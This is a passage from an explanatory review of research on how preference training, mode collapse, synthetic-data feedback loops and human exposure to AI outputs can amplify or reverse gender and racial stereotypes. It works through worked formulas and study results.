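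Reasoning reduced bias substantially in some commercial models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) had models match words to social groups, for example by pairing career and family words with "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means every match follows the stereotype, and 0 means the matches favor neither direction. The table gives averages over 15 stereotypes, with 50 runs of each.

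| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The Claude row compares the same model with and without reasoning. Apsel and Jones then tested words with no social content, such as "cause", which is neutral but often appears near bad things. Reasoning didn't weaken those associations. One explanation is that reasoning gives a model's safety training more chance to take effect when the task involves a well-known stereotype.

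All three studies used tasks with fixed choices. A model that avoids a stereotype in a quiz about bias may still follow it in a story, where nothing draws attention to gender.

### How preference training magnifies a majority

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the version it started from. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model but has the same mathematical optimum.

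Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that this procedure can turn a modest majority among raters into near unanimity in the outputs. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives A with probability *q*, and a share *p* of raters prefers A. A perfectly fitted reward model gives the answers scores *r*_A and *r*_B that reproduce the raters' split:

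*r*_A − *r*_B = log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Training then looks for the new probability of A, written *g*, that maximises the average score minus the penalty:

*g r*_A + (1 − *g*) *r*_B − *β* [*g* log(*g*/*q*) + (1 − *g*) log((1 − *g*)/(1 − *q*))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when *g* equals *q* and grows as they move apart, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, the slope with respect to *g* is zero, which gives

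*g*/(1 − *g*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(1/*β*)

The new odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/*β*, multiplied by the starting odds. If 80% of raters prefer A, their odds are four to one. With *β* = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the new odds are 4^10, or 1,048,576 to one, so A appears 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use a *β* between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows A's share for other values, also with equal starting probabilities.

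| Raters who prefer A | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

Researchers call this preference collapse, a form of mode collapse in which the majority's choice displaces everyone else's. The result assumes that the reward model fits the raters perfectly and that training reaches the exact optimum, though real training may stop well short of it. The formula also treats careless ratings as genuine disagreement. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one popular dataset, and that much of this was probably noise. Favouring the majority can be useful when the minority's votes are mostly mistakes.

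Under the formula, preference training changes a stereotype about gender only if raters prefer one gender, but even a small preference can exaggerate the stereotype or reverse it. If a model makes 75% of its engineers men and raters don't care about the engineer's gender, *p* is 50% and the share stays at 75%. If 60% of raters prefer the version with a woman, even a model that starts with 95% men ends up with only 25% at *β* = 0.1.

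Slocum and colleagues give an example of lost variety that goes against a stereotype. They trained a Mistral model with DPO and had it write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories often repeated the doctor's name, gender and relationship to the patient. Both examples they print are about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father, so the repeated doctor was a woman.

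Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but filled some of them with nonsense words. Slocum and colleagues instead split the penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model close to its starting point. With the variety weight set to 1, an answer preferred 80% of the time makes up about 80% of outputs if the starting probabilities are equal. They found that a lower weight worked better in practice because quality fell as variety increased.

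### Raters favour familiar text

Preference training could also favour conventional answers because raters prefer them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters reward familiarity, a reward model that fits their ratings perfectly will reward it too.

To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Two language models without preference training then measured how predictable each answer was. They modelled the raters' reward as

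reward = true quality + *α* log *p*(answer) + noise

where *p*(answer) is the probability that the untuned model gives the answer. A positive *α* means that raters favour typical text. The estimates were 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one that was one standard deviation more typical raised its chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. The test controlled for correctness but not for clarity, so raters may have favoured some of the predictable answers because they were better written.

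Adding this reward to the earlier formula raises the starting probabilities to a power:

new *p*(answer) ∝ starting *p*(answer)^(1 + *α*/*β*)

This applies to answers of equal true quality. If a story about a male engineer is just as good as one about a female engineer, typicality decides between them. With *α* = 0.57 and *β* = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, which would turn a 75:25 split between men and women into 99.9% men.

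That figure is probably far too high for a long story. The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, but the HelpSteer test used the average over its words and word fragments. Two 200-fragment stories that differ only in the character's gender have almost the same average. If raters respond to that average as the test estimates, their preferences would raise the share of men from 75% to only about 75.6%. The test is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show that this preference strengthens gender stereotypes.

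Zhang and colleagues' remedy, also called Verbalized Sampling, needs no retraining. A user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one. Across poems, stories and jokes, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary request, and larger models benefited more. Most of the gain for jokes came from asking for several at once. People rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities, on a scale from 1 to 4.

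*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for every possible answer. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. The method aims to recover the variety the model had before preference training. If the model already made 75% of engineers men at that point, Verbalized Sampling could undo later amplification but would leave the original stereotype in place, even if it worked perfectly.

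### Describing a mix without producing it

A model whose outputs have lost variety may still contain accurate information about that variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee told GPT-4o to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. They sent each request 200 times at a temperature of 1, and the model returned A every time. Across seven such targets, it gave a single answer in over 94% of calls. When they reversed the probabilities, it switched to B, so it was choosing the option with the higher stated probability rather than always favouring the first one.

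The same model did well when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply. Across five tasks, the total variation distance from the target averaged 0.03 when the model described the distribution and 0.52 when it gave repeated single answers. On some targets, the model's first choice was more than a million times as likely as its second. Jang and colleagues calculate that restoring a 70:30 split in such cases would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

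The problem grew during the training that follows basic text prediction. OLMo 2's developers released versions from every stage, and the average distance from the target rose across them as follows.

| Stage | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 0.236 |
| After learning from example answers | 0.321 |
| After preference training with DPO | 0.411 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

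Preference training is therefore only one of the causes. Jang and colleagues also found a large increase in a Mistral model whose developers describe training on example answers but no reinforcement learning from human feedback. Extra training on code, by contrast, didn't make a Qwen model worse.

Later training doesn't have to reduce variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026), Skobelev, Fithian and Han showed that training on example answers can leave a model either too uniform or too varied. They measured the probability that two independent answers to a prompt match, then divided the model's figure by the figure for the data it should imitate. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and one below 1 means too much. If the data are 75% "he" and 25% "she", two answers match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. If the model produces 90%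 "he" and 10% "she", the probability is 0.82 and the ratio is 1.31.

Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough examples, the ratios for all four came close to 1. For computer programs, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and training moved them towards 1. They also prove that the gap in matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the data and the model, so a model that fits its data closely enough must have roughly the right variety.

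This is consistent with the result on preference collapse. Training on examples fits the model to a distribution, so more data can correct the errors. Preference training instead optimizes for high scores, so more comparisons only bring the model closer to an optimum that may itself be lopsided. Like the measure *A*, the ratio can't detect a reversed stereotype.

### Does less variety mean stronger stereotypes?

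The evidence that later training reduces variety is much stronger than the evidence that this loss of variety strengthens social stereotypes. Much of the evidence on gender in stories about occupations points away from the traditional male default. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models write the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred gender from the character's name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. In every model, the average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in the US workforce.

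The models still ranked occupations in a familiar order, from most female to most male. In all ten models, this order was closer to people's beliefs about which jobs are male or female than to the actual workforce. Later training may therefore weaken or reverse the stereotype for a job such as lawyer without removing the difference between jobs.

Chen and colleagues suspect that training on example answers and preferences produced the extra female characters. They cite GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, which made 82% of its main characters men. But that model differs from newer ones in size and training data. The comparisons of OLMo versions by Thaler and by Gadhia, described earlier, are better controlled and also found more women after instruction training. In Gadhia's study, a large shift appeared after the first stage, training on example answers, so preference training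 can't have caused that shift.

Loss of variety could also create stereotypes by making everyone in a group alike. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement. A model that always gives each group's majority answer would turn a difference of 10 percentage points into one of 100. Jang and colleagues found similar uniformity when GPT-4o answered opinion questions as a person of a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. It gave the same answer in all 50 attempts for 57% of the combinations of person and question.

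They didn't report whether this widened the gaps between groups. They cite work by Boelaert and colleagues that found the gaps shrank, because the simulated people gave similar answers whatever group they belonged to.

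## What happens when models are fed their own outputs?

A model's output can become another model's prompt or a later model's training data. Using an output as a prompt doesn't change either model, but it can change who appears in the resulting pictures.

In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built such a chain from two models. LLaVA-NeXT described the activity or emotion of the person in a photograph in 60 words or fewer, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated a new picture from the description. The photographs came from two collections, one of everyday scenes and one of close-up faces labelled by emotion. The table gives the share of women in some of the categories.

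| Category | Women in the photographs | Women in the redrawn pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Happy faces | 59% | 92% |
| Angry faces | 34% | 84% |
| Angry people in everyday scenes | 14% | 57% |
| Dance and music | 23% | 66% |
| Sports | 9% | 20% |

Most descriptions used neutral words such as "person", even when the person in the picture looked clearly male or female. When these descriptions were used as prompts, the image model filled in the gender from its own defaults.

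Dogan and colleagues link the shift in the emotional pictures to a stereotype of women as more emotional. But in the sports pictures, the share of women doubled, which weakens the usual stereotype. The image model's defaults could explain both results, since they replace whatever mix the photographs had and may be more or less stereotyped than the photographs.

The people in the redrawn pictures were also younger than those in the photographs, and the faces were less often Asian. Among the happy faces, the share of people over 40 fell from 25% to 8%, and the share of Asian people fell from 16% to under 1%. Human annotators labelled the photographs but LLaVA-NeXT labelled the redrawn pictures, so part of each change may come from using a different labeller.

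These results come from one round of describing and redrawing, so they can't show whether a shift grows with every round. In small tests with more rounds, each description and picture soon closely resembled the one before, so Dogan and colleagues used only one round in the main experiments. The resemblance suggests that a chain quickly reaches the models' defaults and stays there. But the tests measured general similarity, and the only five-round run that recorded gender had a single chain for each of seven emotions.

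Dogan and colleagues also traced which parts of a picture influenced LLaVA-NeXT's choice of label. They suggest that the model sometimes relied on irrelevant cues such as hair. For happy faces, the background accounted for 37% of the measured influence, the face for 32% and the hair for 31%. This nearly even split is weak evidence that the model used hair as a shortcut.

### A simple model of the training loop

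In a data feedback loop, a model's outputs enter the data that trains its next version or another model. A short formula shows when such a loop strengthens an association:

*p*_next = (1 − *s*) *p*₀ + *s* *g*(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of men among the training pictures of engineers, and *p*₀ is their share in pictures made by people. The synthetic share, *s*, is the fraction of the new training data that a model generated. A model trained on pictures with a share *p* of men produces pictures with a share *g*(*p*) of men.

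Suppose *p*₀ is 75% and each model squares the odds, as a temperature of 0.5 does in text. Then 90% of the first model's pictures show men. If each later model learns only from the previous model's pictures, the next three training sets are 90%, 98.8% and 99.98% male.

Mixing in human-made pictures limits the share of men in the training data. If 20% of the pictures are synthetic, that share settles at about 79%. It could never pass 80%, even if the model drew only men, because 0.8 × 75% + 20% = 80%. The table lists the long-run results for other mixtures.

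| Synthetic share | Men in the training data | Men in the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 90% |
| 20% | 79% | 93% |
| 50% | 86% | 97.5% |
| 80% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When 20% of the training data is synthetic, the feedback loop raises the share of men in the outputs by only 3 points, from 90% to 93%. The model had already added 15 points before it was trained on any of its own pictures.

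If a model copies its data faithfully, *g*(*p*) equals *p* and the share of men stays at 75% for any value of *s*. The loop compounds only a shift that the model already makes, and that shift can go against the stereotype. If a model halved the odds of a man in each round, an all-synthetic loop would take the share of men from 75% to 60%, 43% and then 27%, replacing the old stereotype with its opposite.

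The formula also leaves out chance. If women appear in 1% of a model's pictures and the next training set contains 100 of those pictures, there is a 37% chance that none shows a woman. The next model then has no examples of women to learn from, and if all later training data is also synthetic, women never reappear. This loss of rare content is part of model collapse, the decline in quality and variety that repeated training on synthetic data can cause.

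Unlike amplification, chance doesn't favour the majority on average. Suppose a faithful model starts from 75% men and each round draws a new training set of the same size from its outputs. Eventually only one gender remains, with a 75% chance that it is men and a 25% chance that it is women.

### A limit on the loop

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general limit on how far a loop can go. In their setting, each round adds *m* examples from people and *k* from the latest model to a growing dataset, and the developer then retrains the model on all of it. Suppose that the share of some group in the outputs never differs from its share in the training data by more than *δ*. However long the loop runs, the outputs then differ from the original human data by at most

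*δ* × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

Since the synthetic share of the new data is *s* = *k*/(*m* + *k*), this limit equals *δ*/(1 − *s*). In the simple model, the first model shifts the share by at most *δ*. A fraction *s* of that shift reaches the next training set, and the next model adds up to *δ* again, so the total shift is at most *δ* + *sδ*. After another round, it is at most *δ* + *sδ* + *s*²*δ*. The terms keep shrinking, and their sum approaches *δ*/(1 − *s*).

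The model that squares the odds never shifts a share by more than about 15 points in one round of training. With a synthetic share of 20%, this limits the total shift to 15/0.8, or just under 19 points, and the actual shift is 18. With a synthetic share of 80%, the limit is 75 points, which is uninformative because the share of men can't rise by more than 25.

The proof assumes that *δ* holds for every mixture the loop might produce and doesn't grow with the dataset. The size of *δ* depends largely on whether the model samples its answers or always gives the most likely one. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female health workers who could be doctors or nurses, two thirds of them labelled "nurse" in the training data. Sampling keeps that proportion in the new labels, while always choosing the most likely answer makes every new label "nurse".

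The first test used a model that labels small pictures, half of which showed dogs. The loop ran for 90 rounds, with the model supplying either 50% or 80% of the new labels. The share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.3 percentage points in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The model also became more accurate as the dataset grew, so a developer who refused to use any of the new data would have missed that improvement.

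The loop had a larger effect on the collection of activity photographs in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which women made up 60 to 80% of the people, with an average of 70%. The first model already labelled 90% of the people in these activities as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels and 97% when it supplied 80%. Activities that leaned male also became more male. As in the simple model, most of the shift occurred before the loop began.

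In both of these tests, the pictures stayed the same and only the labels were fed back into training. In the third test, GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences taken from the web, and its output made up 80% of each round's new training text. Taori and Hashimoto compared ordinary sampling from the more likely words with beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall.

After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search increase exceeded the predicted limit, probably because *δ* didn't stay as small as the first round had suggested. The share of toxic sentences didn't change with sampling and fell by about 3 points with beam search. Neither measure concerns a social group, so the test supports the idea that sampling stabilises a loop but doesn't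 support any claim about stereotypes.

### A loop of generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied gender in a text loop. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. They then had the model write a new set, trained it on that set, and continued this way for five rounds.

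The model generated text in two ways. For seeded text, it continued the first 30 words or word fragments of a real biography, so people had written almost half of the result. For few-shot text, it received three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one from the beginning.

To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies that it hadn't trained on and had it choose between the correct profession and a related one. The equal-opportunity gap for a profession is the model's accuracy on men's biographies minus its accuracy on women's. The combined gap is

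√[(1/28) Σ (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²]

where the sum covers the 28 professions. Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out, so two professions with gaps of 3 and −4 points have a combined gap of about 3.5. The table compares the combined gap with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. It includes a control run in which the model kept training on the human biographies.

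| Extra rounds | Gap, human text | Gap, seeded | Gap, few-shot | MMLU, human text | MMLU, seeded | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 42.14 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 12.57 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 40.31 | 41.97 | 40.55 |
| 2 | 11.31 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 38.19 | 39.54 | 38.80 |
| 3 | 12.44 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 36.29 | 35.54 | 29.23 |
| 4 | 12.57 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 34.57 | 33.82 | 26.85 |
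| 5 | – | 19.38 | 13.45 | – | 32.08 | 24.63 |

Some of the changes within professions were much larger. The alternative to "attorney" was "paralegal", and at the start the model mistook female attorneys for paralegals about 20 points more often than male attorneys. After five rounds of seeded text, the gap was 49 points. The alternative to "nurse" was "physician", and the model mistook male nurses for physicians 9 points more often than female nurses at the start and 43 points more often at the end. But for rappers the gap shrank from 15 points to 5.

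Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general ability declines. The first round of seeded text supports this conclusion, since the gap rose by 2.7 points and the MMLU score barely moved. But the gap grew most in the fourth round, after the MMLU score had fallen from 42 to under 36.

The model's MMLU score fell almost as much in the control run, where it was trained on human text, as it did with seeded text. Most of the decline therefore probably comes from training repeatedly on nothing but biographies, which makes a falling score a poor sign of model collapse in this experiment. The gap stayed between 11.3 and 12.6 in the control run, so extra training alone didn't widen it, and the synthetic text probably did.

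Proskurina and colleagues also note that the model became steadily better at predicting its training text while the gap grew. But they measured this on each round's own training text, and a model can usually predict its own writing more easily, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the model handles human writing.

In another version of the experiment, each round started from the same model, so damage couldn't build up in the parameters. With seeded text, the gap jumped to 17.51 in the first round while the MMLU score stayed at 42. This is the best evidence that bias can increase before general performance declines. Over the next four rounds, the gap varied between 14.15 and 18.34 with no clear trend, which looks more like a single shift than a compounding effect. With few-shot text, the gap rose from 16.39 to 19.66 by the fourth round, then fell to 18.90.

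Proskurina and colleagues report no repeat runs, and the gap sometimes moved by three or four points from one round to the next, so differences of that size could be chance.

In the original experiment, the few-shot gap returned almost to where it began, but this was hardly an improvement, because the MMLU score had fallen to the level of guessing and accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer makes mistakes about both men and women, so the gap between them shrinks. The gap for attorneys, for example, rose to 44 points and then fell to almost zero.

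Results on two other tests of gender bias also differed. In the seeded run, the score on one test doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, while on the other, the share of sentence pairs in which the model favoured the stereotyped sentence fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

The equal-opportunity gap measures how well the model recognises people's professions, not whether the generated biographies contained more female nurses or fewer female engineers, which is the change the simple formula describes. Such a change would also be hard to detect in the seeded text, because the human-written openings can already include "he" or "she".

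### Replacing a dataset with generated pictures

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested whether the loop also changes models that learn from pictures. They started with about 2.8 million captioned web images, had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate a new image from every caption, and replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the originals with the new images. They trained a version of CLIP on each mixture. In a second set of tests, they used a smaller collection to train models that write captions.

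They then looked for bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone. One test measured whether the model found the right picture for a caption more reliably when the picture showed a man. Some biases grew as the share of generated pictures rose, and others shrank. The CLIP models' overall ability to find the right picture stayed about the same.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original images were already biased, so generated ones with similar biases may have added little. Stable Diffusion also drew many faces badly, and a model trained on blurred faces may learn less about gender or age.

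The captions may be a third reason. Chen and colleagues used captions from real images, and when a caption stated a gender, the model didn't have to choose one, as in Seshadri's test with original captions. People who write their own prompts may leave out more details, so the images they post could be more skewed than those in this experiment.

All the pictures came from the same version of Stable Diffusion, so the experiment covers only one round of the feedback loop and can't show whether a bias would compound. The collection was also far smaller than the 400 million image and text pairs used to train the original CLIP, and Chen and colleagues say the effect at that scale is uncertain.

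### People choose which outputs return

The simple formula assumes that generated pictures return to the training data in the same proportions as the model made them. In practice, people discard many of them. Midjourney, a popular image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney images, contains only the enlarged ones.

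Suppose that a model copies its data perfectly and shows each user two pictures of an engineer. If both show men, the user keeps a man. If one shows a man and the other a woman, the user keeps the man with probability *q*. The share of men among the pictures that users keep is then

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*

If users have no preference, *q* is 50% and the share of men stays the same. If they choose the man 60% of the time, the share of men in an all-synthetic loop rises from 75% to 79%, 82% and then 85%. If they choose the man 40% of the time, it falls to 71%, 67% and then 63%. People's choices about which pictures to keep are enough to shift the share, even if nobody's beliefs change.

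Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the general case. They give every picture *x* a reward *r*(*x*), which stands for how much people like it, and assume that the chance of picking it from a set is proportional to *e*^*r*(*x*). When the sets are very large, each round of picking and retraining gives

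*p*_next(*x*) = *p*(*x*) *e*^*r*(*x*) / (average of *e*^*r* over the model's pictures)

Each round multiplies the odds of the group of pictures people prefer by the same factor, and leaves the odds unchanged if people like both groups equally. After *t* rounds, the result is identical to preference training with a penalty weight *β* of 1/*t*, even though the developers may never have intended to train on anyone's preferences. Ten rounds correspond to a *β* of 0.1, a common setting. If people favour men by 60 to 40, ten rounds raise the share of men from 75% to 99.4%.

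Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without fresh human data, the loop ends with only the highest-reward pictures. If the developer mixes in human data every round, the average reward still rises above its starting level. The model also stays within a fixed distance of the human data if the ratio of synthetic to human data is below 1/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of pictures in each set. For Midjourney's sets of four, this condition means that less than a quarter of the training data can be synthetic.

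They illustrated this with small pictures of ten kinds of object and animal. In each round, a model generated 50,000 pictures, and a simulated user picked 2,500 for the next round of training. When the user preferred aeroplanes, the model soon produced almost nothing else.

In another run, the simulated user preferred pictures that a classifier could identify confidently, whatever they showed. The proportions of the ten categories still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. When two thirds of the training data were human-made pictures, the proportions stayed roughly even.

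These pictures contain no people, but something similar could happen with pictures of people. If a model draws male engineers more convincingly than female ones, users who want a good picture will keep more pictures of men. The people choosing may also be unrepresentative. Ferbach and colleagues mention an earlier dataset of rated images in which, according to its documentation, most of the raters came from rich Western countries.

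They cite Chen and colleagues and the 2024 paper *Fairness Feedback Loops* by Wyllie and colleagues as evidence that retraining on selected outputs can amplify bias, but Chen and colleagues' results were mixed.

### How much training data is already synthetic?

Generated images had entered at least one major training dataset by 2024. Ferbach and colleagues cite an analysis that found them in LAION-5B, though this finding doesn't show how large a share of the dataset they made up.

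Developers also make synthetic data on purpose. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and 10 specialists in its responsible use, all at organisations in the United States. The developers described using one model's output at nearly every stage of making another, including the first stage of training. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and IBM have reported using synthetic data or advertised that their models can produce it.

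The interviews took place in mid-2024 and don't give percentages, so they can't supply a value for *s*, but they do help with *g*. The developers had trouble generating data that portrayed underrepresented groups accurately, and most checked synthetic data by looking through a few examples. A skew of ten or twenty points in a large dataset would be easy to miss that way. But some developers used synthetic data to make their datasets more diverse, which could weaken a stereotype.

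Much of the generated data used to train a model comes from a different model. That breaks the feedback loop only if the two models have different biases. When occupations were ranked by the share of women in generated images, the order was nearly the same for all five image models in Girrbach's study, so training on one model's images instead of another's might make little difference.

The experiments described here show that a feedback loop can compound a bias under controlled conditions. None of them followed a commercial model from one version to the next, so they don't show that this has happened in a product that people use. A change in bias between two versions of a commercial model wouldn't be enough to show that a loop caused it, because developers usually change the human data, the training method and the sampling settings at the same time.

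### Slowing or stopping the loop

Using less synthetic data or generating it more faithfully lowers the limit *δ*/(1 − *s*). Cutting the synthetic share from 80% to 60% halves the limit, and so does halving *δ*. A developer who generates training data on purpose controls both. Sampling text at a temperature of 1, or pictures with little guidance, should keep the proportions closer to what the model learned, although the individual outputs may be worse.

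Keeping the original human data helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose the developer of the odds-squaring model keeps every old picture and each round adds a batch of generated ones as large as the original set. After three rounds, 90% of the accumulated pictures show men, compared with 99.98% if each batch replaces the last. The share still rises towards 100%, because the original pictures make up a shrinking part of the total. A steady supply of new human-made pictures would let the share level off below 100%. Proskurina and colleagues cite several studies in which retaining enough human data prevented or reduced model collapse, but a model can avoid collapse and still be biased.

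Some filters remove synthetic material before training. If half of the new data is synthetic and a filter removes 90% of the synthetic material without discarding anything else, the synthetic share falls to about 9%. In the simple model, the share of men in the training data then settles at 76.5% instead of 86%. Other filters keep the best-looking outputs. This selection can introduce its own skew, as the simulated user did by preferring confidently identified pictures.

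Watermarking makes filtering easier. The developer hides a signal in each output that software can detect later, then excludes anything that carries it from the training data. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations because they worried that their translation model was training on its own translations. But a watermark identifies only the output of systems that add one, and it helps only developers who can detect it.

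## Do people who see the outputs carry the stereotypes forward?

Even if a developer filtered every generated picture out of the training data, people would still see those pictures. Someone who has seen hundreds of pictures of male engineers may come to think of engineers as men, and then photograph, describe or hire engineers accordingly. This can strengthen the stereotype in a later model only if seeing the outputs changes people's judgements, the change lasts and affects what they decide or create, and enough of the result reaches that model's training data. Researchers have tested the effect on judgements several times but have hardly tested whether it lasts, and none of the experiments described here measured the effect on a later model.

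### Pictures of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot ran the most direct test in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. By their figures, men of all races hold only 44.3% of these jobs in the United States.

In the experiment, 100 participants each made 100 choices. For each choice, they saw photographs of six real people (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, white, Asian and Black) and picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. One group then viewed Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, which is about how long people look at an image on a phone. A control group viewed abstract patterns (fractals) instead. Both groups then made the 100 choices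 again.

| Person chosen | Before AI managers | After AI managers | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

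White men gained 5.8 percentage points after the AI pictures and lost 1.1 after the fractals, a statistically significant difference. More than half of the gain came at the expense of Asian women. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave similar results.

The participants moved only about a ninth of the way from their starting point of 32% to the 85% in the pictures. They knew that the pictures were meant to show financial managers, and some may have treated them as a hint about the expected answer. The control group saw fractals, which give no such hint, so the comparison can't rule this out. A control group that saw a balanced set of managers would have tested the effect of the skew better.

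### Learning from a biased system

Glickman and Sharot also reproduced more of the feedback loop, using a task with correct answers. Fifty people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

Another 50 people then did the task with the network. They gave their own answer first, saw the network's answer and could change their mind. Before working with the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they weren't simply copying it.

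When a similar group saw other people's answers instead, their own hardly changed. The comparison isn't quite even, because those people's answers were less biased than the network's. Glickman and Sharot therefore also misled two groups about where the answers came from. Participants who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person reached 55.3% in the last block, and those who saw human answers labeled as AI reached 54.6%. Both the network's stronger bias and the AI label seem to have contributed.

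The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When it learned from correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When it learned from random answers with the same small bias, it classified every group of faces as more sad. A generator that samples its outputs doesn't have to amplify a bias in this way. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the last participants' answers, so the experiment covers only one round from people to a machine and back, and doesn't show that the bias would grow in a second round.

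### Search images and written résumés

Two experiments by Guilbeault's team give further evidence of how search images affect people. In the 2024 experiment, participants rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). On average, their ratings were 0.06 further from zero after image searches than after news searches, or about 3 percentage points if the scale is read as a gender ratio. For "model", the average was −0.62 after images and −0.32 after text. The text searches had no measurable effect compared with searches for unrelated things such as apples.

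The 2025 experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues had 459 participants. Some searched for a picture of each occupation, uploaded it and estimated the average age of people in that job, while a control group searched for unrelated things. Compared with the control group's estimates, theirs were 1.75 years lower after they uploaded a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after they uploaded a picture of a man. But the participants chose the pictures themselves, and someone who already thinks of the people in a job as young may be more likely to pick a picture of a woman.

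A second comparison partly deals with this problem. In the control group, people who thought of an occupation as mostly female estimated the average age of its workers as 2.15 years lower than people who thought of it as mostly male did. The corresponding gap between pictures of women and men was 0.84 years wider.

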